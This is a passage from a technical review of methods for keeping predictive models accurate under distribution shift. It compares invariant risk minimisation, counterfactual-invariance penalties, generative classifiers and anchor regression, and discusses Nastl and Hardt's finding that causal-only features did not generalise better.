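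In all these simulations, the researchers drew the mechanisms independently and usually changed one at a time. The results therefore show how quickly models relearn when the independence assumption holds, but not how often real shifts are of this kind.

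## Can a model be trained to stay reliable when the target causes the features?

Training can improve the reliability of a model that predicts a target from its effects if some of those effects arise in the same way in every domain and the method can separate them from the others. The models in the relearning experiments received labels from the new domain, whereas the methods below aim to produce a model that predicts accurately there without them.

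### Why predicting from causes can leave nothing

The usual approach is to predict the target from its direct causes, because if there are no hidden common causes, the target's relationship to them changes only when its own mechanism does. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. This method uses data from several domains to look for inputs whose relationship to the target is stable in this way.

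This suits inputs such as age or blood pressure, but a single pixel isn't a meaningful cause of anything. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the two fictional students, therefore learns features from the raw input. The aim is for the same linear predictor to be optimal on those features in every training domain. The method penalises the slope of each domain's error with respect to the predictor's parameters. The slope is zero if no small change to the predictor would reduce the error in that domain.

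The standard test is Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits, which Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) describe in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A program then switches a quarter of the labels at random and colours each image to match its label with a probability that depends on the domain:

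| | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 90% | 80% | 10% |

The shape causes the label, and the label causes the colour. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data, so it produces a model that predicts from colour, which matches the label 85% of the time on average, compared with 75% for shape. On the test data, this model is right 10% of the time. The training data contain evidence of this problem, because colour's reliability differs between the two training domains and shape's does not.

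Invariant risk minimisation should detect this, but in Salaudeen and Koyejo's test it scored 10.0% in the reversed domain, the same as ordinary training. When they chose each method's settings using labelled data from that domain, it scored 51.0% and ordinary training scored 26.5%. The choice of settings matters because a model that relies on colour scores best on any data resembling the training data.

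On Colored MNIST, the recipe can use a cause of the label. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, built an artificial data set in which no input causes the label. The label is a coin toss, and the two inputs are imperfect copies of it. One copy is right 75% of the time in every domain, while the other is right 95% and 70% of the time in the training domains and 10% at test. A predictor restricted to the label's causes has no inputs, so it guesses and is right half the time. A predictor that used only the stable copy would be right 75% of the time in every domain.

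The recipe misses the stable copy because it protects against changes to every mechanism except the target's own, including those that produce the target's effects. Jiang and Veitch protect against fewer changes, so a predictor can safely use more inputs. Invariant risk minimisation also found the stable copy and reached 74.9% accuracy, because it looks for stable relationships whether or not they run from cause to effect.

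If the label also became rarer or more common, a predictor based on the stable copy would still need the correction for label shift.

### Which constraint fits which direction

If engineers know which attribute misleads a model, they can penalise the model for relying on it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right penalty depends on the causal direction. They call the attribute Z and the prediction f(X), and require that

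f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′

Here X(z) is the input that would have arisen if Z had been z. For example, a predicted film rating shouldn't change if the same reviewer, with the same opinion, had written about a romance instead of a comedy.

Nobody can observe both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues work out what the requirement implies for ordinary data:

- In anticausal prediction, f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.
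- In causal prediction, if Y and Z share a common cause, f(X) must be independent of Z.

In both cases, a predictor that meets the requirement uses only the part of the input that Z doesn't influence. When predicting a rating from a review, that part is an effect of the rating. It is related to genre only because ratings are, so the relationship disappears among reviews with the same rating. Suppose a predictor of this kind recognises 90% of positive reviews and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones:

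| | Comedies | Horror films |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that are positive | 80% | 40% |
| Predicted positive, among positive reviews | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted positive, among negative reviews | 10% | 10% |
| Predicted positive, among all reviews | 74% | 42% |

Forcing the entries in the last row to be equal would cause more mistakes about at least one genre. Forcing them to be equal is the same error as matching features between domains with different class frequencies.

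Now suppose the target is whether readers mark a product review as helpful. This is causal prediction, because readers vote after reading the text. Let Z be the sentiment of the review. Books might attract both more positive reviews and more generous voters, which would link sentiment to votes even if sentiment didn't affect how readers vote. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are well written. Among positive reviews, readers mark 90% of the well-written ones and 50% of the others as helpful. Among negative reviews, the figures are 50% and 10%.

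A predictor based on writing quality is then independent of sentiment, as it should be. But among the reviews marked helpful, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are well written. Requiring independence given Y would therefore wrongly penalise this predictor.

As an exception, the constraint for causal prediction is again independence given Y if Y and Z are related only because of which cases entered the data, and not through a common cause. This also requires that the part of the input unaffected by Z, together with Z itself, contains everything the input reveals about Y. An engineer therefore has to know why Y and Z are related, as well as whether the prediction is causal or anticausal.

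If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the two constraints are well-known definitions of fairness. Independence of f(X) and Z is demographic parity, meaning each group receives the same distribution of predictions. Independence of f(X) and Z given Y is equalised odds, which for yes-or-no predictions means equal error rates in each group. The two definitions usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness, under which changing someone's protected attribute would not change their prediction, implies one or the other depending on the causal structure. They leave open whether this is a good ethical reason to choose one definition over the other.

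### What the wrong constraint does

Veitch and colleagues apply a constraint by adding a penalty to the training error. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1, either overall or separately within each class. They tested both versions on BERT, a pretrained language model.

In one test, they predicted the scores of Amazon clothing reviews after adding meaningless suffixes to the words "the" and "and". The suffix depended on a random variable Z that was related to the score in the training data. They treated the task as anticausal because reviewers write the text to explain the score. Switching the suffix changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the mismatched penalty. The mismatched penalty also reduced accuracy when it was strong enough to work.

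Training with the wrong penalty can be worse than training with none. When a model was trained to predict from a review whether the product was in the "Clothing" category, with sentiment as Z, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

They also tested a data set of sentence pairs where the model decides whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain words like "not", so models use these words as a shortcut. Annotators had written the sentences to fit a given label, which makes the task anticausal. The penalty within each class greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The overall penalty did not improve on the unpenalised model. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input.

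Veitch and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new domains where P(Y) stays the same and only the common cause or the selection that links Y and Z changes. In anticausal prediction, among the predictors that meet the requirement, the one that does best in training also does best in the new domain. In causal prediction with a common cause, the proof needs further assumptions, such as that the common cause and the stable part of the input have separate, additive effects on the target. The guarantee is therefore more general in the anticausal direction, where the usual recipe may not help.

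Meeting the requirement can force a predictor to ignore useful information. If reviewers use the word "hilarious" only for good comedies, it identifies a good film in every domain. But genre influences whether the word appears, so the predictor has to ignore it. The penalties are also only a proxy for the requirement, because a model can satisfy the independence condition without meeting the requirement.

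### When nobody has recorded the misleading attribute

The penalties require a record of Z, or of something close to it. Jiang and Veitch avoid this requirement by using several training domains. They assume that the label and a hidden attribute Z share a hidden common cause, that only the distribution of this common cause differs between domains, and that Z influences some parts of the input but not others. They also assume that these two groups of parts don't influence each other, just as one could change the object in a photograph without affecting the background.

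Their model has a part g for the stable inputs and a part h for the unstable ones. For domain e, it adds them together:

fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ h(X)

The outputs are scores for each class, and the matrix Mₑ determines how to use the unstable inputs in that domain. Training has to satisfy three conditions:

1. g alone predicts well in every training domain.
2. g and h together predict as well as possible in each domain, with a separate Mₑ for each.
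3. g(X) and h(X) are independent given Y, as the assumed causal graph implies.

Independence given Y is hard to measure, so the method only penalises correlation between g and h within each class. In a new domain, an engineer can use g alone or adjust the final linear layer with a few labelled examples.

| | Artificial data | With 10 new labels | Colored MNIST | With 10 new labels | Tumour images |
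|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0% | 11.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 70.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 74.9% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| Jiang and Veitch's method | 74.8% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 85.3% | 77.7% |

The tumour images come from Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, one of which serves as the test domain. On the other two data sets, ten labels raise the accuracy above 75% because they show that the unstable input's correlation with the label has reversed. Once the model is adjusted for the reversal, a colour that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time.

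The Colored MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because Jiang and Veitch chose each method's settings on a validation domain where the reversal had already happened, with colour agreeing with the label only 20% of the time. The data set also can't show whether a method suits anticausal prediction. The joint distribution of shape and label is the same in every domain, so each method would perform the same whether the shape caused the label or the label caused the shape. On Camelyon17, the lead of about six points comes from five runs with standard errors of two to three points.

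Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, assume that both the label and the domain influence the input. Their method first learns features that reflect both influences, then condenses these into features that should be independent of the domain given the label. One penalty compares average features across domains, and another compares the predicted labels with those expected if someone set the label directly. Training minimises the error in the worst domain. They use measure theory to describe mechanisms as conditional probabilities instead of equations, which lets them cover both interventions that override a variable's usual causes and those that only weaken them.

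Behnam and Wang report 84.4% on Camelyon17, compared with 65.5% for the best of ten other methods, and 99.2% on Colored MNIST. The Colored MNIST figure can't come from the standard version of the dataset, because a predictor that ignores colour can't expect to exceed 75% on it. They give the Camelyon17 result as 87% elsewhere. They don't include ordinary training in the comparison. Matching the average features is weaker than independence, since two domains can have the same average but different distributions.

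### Modelling how the target produces the input

Another approach is to learn the mechanism P(X|Y) and use it to infer Y from X. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that a simple mechanism can have a complicated inverse. For instance, multiplying two primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A model that learns the inverse directly may therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if the mechanism still applies to them.

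Kilbertus and colleagues propose searching through possible causes and using a causal model to check which would produce the observed effect. To recognise a cat in a photograph, a program could render many objects from every angle until one picture matches. An ordinary classifier would suggest which objects to try first. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search finds a valid cause whenever one exists, if the causal model is known and deterministic and there are finitely many possible causes. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the hard part is obtaining the causal model.

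A generative classifier is a statistical version of this idea. It learns P(X|Y) from data and chooses the class y with the highest P(x|y) P(y). *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds such classifiers from modern image and text generators. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it, uses the generator to remove the noise once for each class, conditioned on that class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. For text, it chooses the class for which the generator assigns the text the highest probability.

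They compared these classifiers with ordinary training and three methods against shortcuts. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair. Few men in the data are blond, so models learn to use a person's sex as a shortcut. The shifted accuracy in the table is for the worst group, a new hospital, or both a later period and the worst region:

| | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary, shifted | Best other method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
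|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best under all five shifts, though on CelebA by only half a point. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and chose the settings without using any data from the shifted domains, so this comparison is fairer than the Colored MNIST one above. But on CivilComments, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on familiar data. Li and colleagues also say that running these classifiers currently takes too much computation to be practical, especially for images, because the generator has to process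 each picture many times for every class.

They argue that an ordinary classifier stops learning from most examples once a shortcut classifies them correctly, whereas a generative classifier has to model the whole input. They measured how strongly each comment changed the models during training. Comments that fitted the shortcut soon stopped affecting the ordinary classifier but continued to affect the generative one. Adding a model of P(X) to an ordinary classifier of the same size did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the addition and 35.7% without it, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier.

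This advantage isn't guaranteed. With unlimited data and perfect models, Bayes' rule gives the same P(Y|X) that an ordinary classifier would learn. On Colored MNIST, a perfect generative classifier would also rely on colour, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. The benefit must come from how the two kinds of model learn from limited data.

Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that models each class as a bell curve. If the features are independent within each class, the weight on a feature is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. Suppose a genuine feature averages −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each class, and a shortcut equals −1 or 1 and matches the class 90% of the time. The weights are 2/0.0225, or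 about 89, for the genuine feature and 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, for the shortcut. If the standard deviation of the genuine feature rises to 0.6, its weight falls to about 5.6, only slightly more than the shortcut's.

In their simulations with the smaller standard deviation, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, needed thousands. With the larger standard deviation, the generative classifier did worse on both familiar and shifted data. It therefore relies most on the features that vary least within a class, which may not be the ones with a stable mechanism.

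The benchmark results also don't show that the causal direction was responsible for the improvement. Toxicity labels, such as those in CivilComments, normally come from people who have read the comment, so the task is causal, but the generative classifier still improved worst-group accuracy.

### How these methods compare with ordinary training

On standard benchmarks with uniform rules, methods for new domains "do not consistently improve over" ordinary training, as Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) put it in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*. They attribute this partly to a mismatch between the assumed causal structure and the real problem. Results for Camelyon17 show why uniform rules matter:

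| Reported by | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Jiang and Veitch's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Veitch | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Behnam and Wang | Not tested | 52.0% | 60.5% | 84.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 78.3% | Not tested | Not tested | 90.8% |

Jiang and Veitch's method scored 17 points lower in Behnam and Wang's test than in its own paper. Ordinary training scored slightly higher in Li and colleagues' test than Jiang and Veitch's method did in either. The tests used different networks and training procedures, so we can learn little about the methods by comparing scores across rows. In each row, the new method's developers ran the comparison.

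Greater stability can also come with much lower accuracy. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method separates causes from effects by requiring the two to be independent given the target, within each domain. The better of two versions scored between 53% and 60% in all three Colored MNIST domains, where guessing would give about 50%. They also tested it on telling urban subjects, such as houses, from non-urban ones, such as giraffes. In one domain, the urban pictures were cartoons and the non-urban ones were paintings. A second domain reversed this, and a third contained only photographs.

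| Accuracy when tested on | Urban cartoons, non-urban paintings | Urban paintings, non-urban cartoons | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.2% | 42.8% | 97.6% |
| Salaudeen and Koyejo's method, better version | 62.8% | 62.3% | 65.0% |

The second model is the better choice if the style is likely to reverse, but ordinary training is much better if most of the images to classify will be photographs.

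Newer methods try not to rely on one fixed constraint. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim train a model for the worst case among the target distributions that are causally plausible given the training data. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, they report 76% accuracy, roughly the highest possible using shape alone. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and four other methods score about 10%.

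Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer the right constraint from the data. The candidate constraints require the features to be independent of the domain given the target, the features to be independent of the domain overall, or the target to have the same distribution given the features in every domain. The method gradually puts more weight on the constraint it can satisfy while still predicting well. It has to consider accuracy because features that ignore the input satisfy the first two constraints perfectly. The training domains must also differ in ways that distinguish the candidates. Behnam and Wang report the best accuracy so far on three standard image benchmarks.

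## Do predictors built on causes hold up better in real data?

In all 16 data sets that Nastl and Hardt tested, models that used every available input were at least as accurate in a new domain, within the margin of error, as models that used only causes of the target. This counts against the common advice to use only causes as inputs when a model has to work in a new domain. It doesn't refute the independence assumption, which implies only that a causal predictor stays correct when nothing but the distribution of the causes changes.

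### Sixteen prediction tasks

The data are tables of records about people, schools and colleges, and the targets include illness, income and voting. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift that Gardner and colleagues published in 2023. Each task has natural domains, such as regions or types of insurance. These are five of the tasks:

| Target | Trained on | Tested on | Causal features | Causal or arguably causal | All features |
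|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White people | People of other races | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US regions | New England | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Public health insurance | People without a disability | People with a disability | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| High blood pressure | People of normal weight or less | Overweight people | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Death in hospital | Patients with other insurance | Patients on Medicare | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

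Nastl and Hardt used medical and social research to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The wider group of arguably causal features also includes those that influence the target but may also be influenced by it, and those that plausibly influence the target. Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the target.

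For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The anticausal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. They also include health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

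For each task and group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, or about 42,000 models in total. They chose the settings using only data from the training domains, then compared accuracy in the old and new domains:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both old and new domains, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
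| Models with only causal features gave nearly everyone the majority answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell about equally with all features and with arguably causal ones | 15 of 16 |

The best models' advantage over always giving the same answer varied widely. For income in New England, the constant answer was about 60% accurate and the best models were about 80% accurate. For diabetes, the best model was only about one percentage point more accurate than the constant answer.

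The lists of causal features are often too short to predict much. Someone's sex, education, marital status and whether they used to smoke rarely put their chance of diabetes above 50%, so a model with only these features is most accurate when it predicts "no" for almost everyone. Comparing it with a model that has all 25 features mainly shows how much information each has. The arguably causal features allow a fairer comparison of stability, and models that use them are about as stable as models that use every feature.

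Accuracy is also an imperfect test of the theory, which predicts that a causal model should stay calibrated, meaning that its probabilities should match the observed rates. Suppose a causal model correctly gives half the people in one town a 10% risk and the other half a 40% risk. Both risks are below 50%, so it predicts "no" for everyone and is right 75% of the time. In another town 80% of people are in the high-risk group, so the model is right only 66% of the time, although its probabilities are still correct. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion with balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but that measure doesn't test calibration either.

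Mistakes in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly in an online learning tool. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is surely a cause of the answer. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools. Leaving out the skill may therefore have helped because the models had seen too few examples of the skills that the new schools practise.

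Nastl and Hardt tried invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. They also ran algorithms that search for causes in the data, which usually found none. Two of these algorithms classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and another classified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

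### Why effects can help when they fail alone

Five of the tasks (predicting diabetes, high blood pressure, income, unemployment and poverty) have anticausal features. Models that used only these features were no more accurate in the training domains than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding the anticausal features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, a result Nastl and Hardt call "astounding".

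The result is less surprising given that accuracy changes only when a probability crosses 50%. Suppose 13% of people have a disease, and a symptom multiplies the odds of disease by 4. Someone with the symptom has a 37% chance of disease, so the best answer is still "no" for everyone. A risk factor that alone raises the chance to 30% doesn't change any answers either. But someone with both has a 63% chance, so the best answer for them becomes "yes".

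The same example shows why predicting from effects alone can fail in a new domain. If the risk factor becomes so common that 25% of people have the disease, someone with the symptom has a 57% chance of having it. A model that uses only the symptom will wrongly keep predicting "no". For someone with both the symptom and the risk factor, the chance is still 63%.

This follows from the formula of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which the distribution of the causes cancels out when the inputs include both causes and effects. Under the independence assumption, we would therefore expect these results for anticausal features if the main change was in the distribution of the causes. The results don't show that this happened, because other combinations of changes could produce the same pattern.

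### The guarantee for the worst case

The theoretical case for using only causes is a guarantee about the worst possible shift, which Nastl and Hardt take from a 2018 paper by Nicolai Meinshausen. Suppose the target Y is a function of its direct causes plus noise, and let θ stand for the weights that a predictor f gives to the features X. The causal weights then satisfy

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_a E_a[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

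Here E_a is the average after someone sets the features to the values a, and ℓ is the prediction error. For each choice of weights, we find the values a that make the average error largest (the supremum, sup), then choose the weights that minimize this largest error.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear predictor with squared error. With the causal weights, the only error is the noise, whatever values the features take. Any other weights add an error that depends on the features and can become arbitrarily large as their values change.

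Judging a predictor by its worst case over shifts of any size is an extreme standard. Suppose a cause C has variance 1, the target Y equals C plus noise with variance 1, and a measurement M equals Y plus further noise with variance 1, all normally distributed. The best prediction from C alone is C itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both inputs is the average of C and M, with an error of 1/2. If the measuring instrument later adds a constant d to every reading, the second prediction shifts by d/2 and its error becomes 1/2 + d²/4.

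| Constant added to the readings | Error using the cause only | Error using both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 |

Leaving out the measurement helps only if d exceeds about 1.4, or roughly 80% of the readings' original standard deviation. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations in which they shifted the target, the features or their hidden common causes by increasing amounts. Using all features was best except when the shift was large and affected only the anticausal features. In that case, using only the causes was better.

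The guarantee also has conditions that real data may not meet. The features must include every direct cause of the target, the mechanism must stay the same, and the shift must act on the features, not directly on the target. In several of the 16 tasks, the domain probably influences the target. Some public health insurance in the United States is specifically for people with disabilities, so a model trained on people without a disability can't learn how disability affects coverage. Being overweight raises blood pressure, but the model for high blood pressure is trained only on people who aren't overweight.

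Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem and dispute only how realistic its assumptions are. They mention two medical cases where causal methods might be more useful. In one, a model was meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the training data, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. In the other, models trained on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 got much worse when the hospital changed its computer system in 2008. The models held up surprisingly well when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, which may be closer to the real causes.

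### Do reweighted domains share a best classifier?

As a first step towards explaining their results, Nastl and Hardt suggest that if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one domain is also the most accurate in every other. In a reweighting, a case with features x and label y becomes w(x,y) times as common. Any two domains in which the same cases can occur are reweightings of each other, so the claim needs a restriction on the weights.

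For a label with two values, the new odds are

new odds of Y = 1 given x = old odds × w(x,1) / w(x,0)

The best classifier predicts "yes" when the odds are above 1. Under covariate shift, the weights depend only on the features, so the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the suggestion is correct.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label, and the suggestion can fail. If prevalence at the clinic falls from 20% to 1%, the chance of disease after a positive test falls from 69% to 8%, so the best classifier no longer predicts disease for a patient who tests positive.

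The suggestion still holds under label shift if the features nearly determine the label. The fall from 20% to 1% divides the odds by about 25, so the best answer stays "yes" for anyone whose chance of disease was above 96%. For smaller shifts, the features don't need to be so informative. In the diabetes task, the share of people with diabetes rises from roughly 13% to 17.5%. If this were a pure label shift, it would multiply the odds by about 1.4 and change the best answer only for people whose chance was between about 41% and 50%. Few people are likely to be in that range, so the same classifier could be nearly optimal in both domains even though its probabilities would be too low in the second.

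The argument for covariate shift also gives a reason to keep features that aren't causes. If the weights depend on a feature that the model leaves out, P(Y|X) for the remaining features can change. Leaving out age had this effect in the earlier example of exercise and heart disease. Age is a cause of heart disease, but a feature that only stands in for an unrecorded cause can help in the same way. Nastl and Hardt found that removing some features that are neither causes nor effects, such as marital status in the income task and the hospital in a sepsis task, noticeably reduced accuracy in the new domain. They suggest that these features carry information about people's social and economic circumstances, or about which patients a hospital serves.

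### Were the causal features really stable?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that the features listed as causal did not have the stability the theory requires. They looked at the three tasks in which causal features had fallen furthest behind (income, public insurance and voting) and used Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift for each feature. Several causal features had some of the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the insurance task. Many of the other features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or there were hidden common causes, and that it's no surprise that models did better with the stable features included.

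A third explanation is possible if these measurements compare each feature with the target separately. The relationship between race and income can change because education or occupation is distributed differently in New England, even if income depends on all its causes together in the same way there. So a large shift for one cause is weak evidence that the whole mechanism has changed.

Machlanski and colleagues also reverse the ranking in a simulation. They generate the target as

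y = ax + s b·r + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features that they call non-causal, and a and b are fixed weights. In the training data s is 1. If s stays at 1, the model with all features wins, but if s changes to −1, the model that uses only x wins.

With a single feature r, weights of 1, and independent variables that each have variance 1, the model with only x has a mean squared error of 2 both when s = 1 and when s = −1. The model with both features has an error of 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1. For values in between, the model with both features has the lower error as long as s stays above 1/2, which means until the relationship has lost half its strength.

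The simulation shows that a reversed relationship harms prediction, but not that causes are safer than other features. In the equation, r helps to produce y, so by the usual definition r is a cause too. If the sign of a had changed instead, the model that relied only on x would have failed badly. The winning model is protected because it uses the feature whose relationship with y stayed the same.

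In their reply, Machlanski and colleagues concede that non-causal relationships can be stable across the domains in a given study, that a larger set of features is more likely to include stable ones, and that dropping symptoms when predicting an illness wastes information. They also accept that a non-causal feature may keep its advantage under a small shift. In their view, the results show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in these data sets, but don't show how well causal predictors do when those assumptions hold.

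Nastl and Hardt say much the same about the assumptions as Machlanski and colleagues. The main difference is that Nastl and Hardt want supporters of causal methods to produce real data sets on which the methods work, while Machlanski and colleagues object that nobody checked whether the features were stable before selecting them. But checking stability in the new domain requires labels from it, and someone with enough of those could retrain the model. Invariant causal prediction checks stability across the training domains instead, but it identified causes in only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt could run it.

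### Several things change at once

Nastl and Hardt also measured how much the inputs, the labels and the relationship between them changed from the old domain to the new one. All three distances were above zero in all 16 tasks. On its own, this is weak evidence that no task is a clean example of covariate shift or label shift, because an estimated distance is almost never exactly zero. The distances also can't show which kind of shift was largest. Those for concept shift range from 0.01 to 47 billion, so they must depend heavily on the number of features in a task and their units.

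The label distances are easier to interpret because in most tasks they match the square of the change in the share of people with the label. On that reading, the share changed by less than 2 percentage points in the unemployment task and by about 41 in the public insurance task. A change in P(Y) does not by itself mean label shift, since a change in the causes can also change P(Y).

Such changes can account for most of a model's lost accuracy. In the diabetes task, always answering "no" was 4.7 points less accurate in the new domain because diabetes was more common there. The trained models lost between about 4 and 5 points, whichever features they used. Choosing more stable features could hardly have prevented this loss, since always answering "no" uses no features and lost about as much.

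Hospitals differ in even more ways. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) combined nine databases covering 400,000 patients from intensive care units on three continents. The share of records in which circulatory failure followed within eight hours ranged from 1.2% at a Chinese children's hospital to 17.8% in a database of American hospitals. The databases also differed in equipment, prescribing habits and rules about which patients to include. Even the definition of the target varied, because two databases contained few blood pressure readings and the researchers had to use another method to identify patients without circulatory failure.

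### A penalty between the two extremes

Anchor regression uses every feature, not only the causes, but penalises a model whose average error differs from zero in any training domain. Londschien and colleagues give the example of drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs should affect blood pressure in the same way everywhere, but their association with death depends on how ill patients must be before doctors prescribe them, which varies between hospitals.

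If r is the difference between the actual and predicted value for one patient, nₑ is the number of patients in domain e, and r̄ₑ is the average of r there, the method minimises

Σₑ [ Σ r² + (γ − 1) nₑ r̄ₑ² ]

With γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on making the average error the same in every domain. For example, say two models are tested at two hospitals with 100 patients each. The first has a total squared error of 200, but its predictions are too low by 0.2 on average at one hospital and too high by 0.2 at the other. The second has a total squared error of 210 and an average error of zero at both. With γ = 1 the first model has the lower loss. With γ = 5 its penalty is (5 − 1) × (100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.2²) = 32, which raises its loss to 232, so the second model is preferred.

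For linear models, the method minimises the worst-case error over shifts that resemble the differences between the training domains but may be larger. The parameter γ sets how much larger, whereas Meinshausen's theorem allows shifts of unlimited size. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted decision trees, but it has no comparable guarantee.

They tested both versions on databases not used in training. When predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the tree version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital database. The linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% on three databases. To judge whether such small gains matter, they calculated how many patients from the new database it would take to train an equally accurate model on that database alone. In the best cases, the penalty roughly doubled that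 number.

The gains tended to be largest for the databases that differed most from the training data. They also depend on choosing γ well, which is hard without labels from the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that worked best on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which is reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most unusual ones. They did not sort the features by causal role, so their results support penalising unstable relationships but don't show whether the stable ones were causal.

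For five of the six main databases, data from other hospitals were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. At the children's hospital, a model predicting creatinine trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients matched the penalised models trained on all six main databases.
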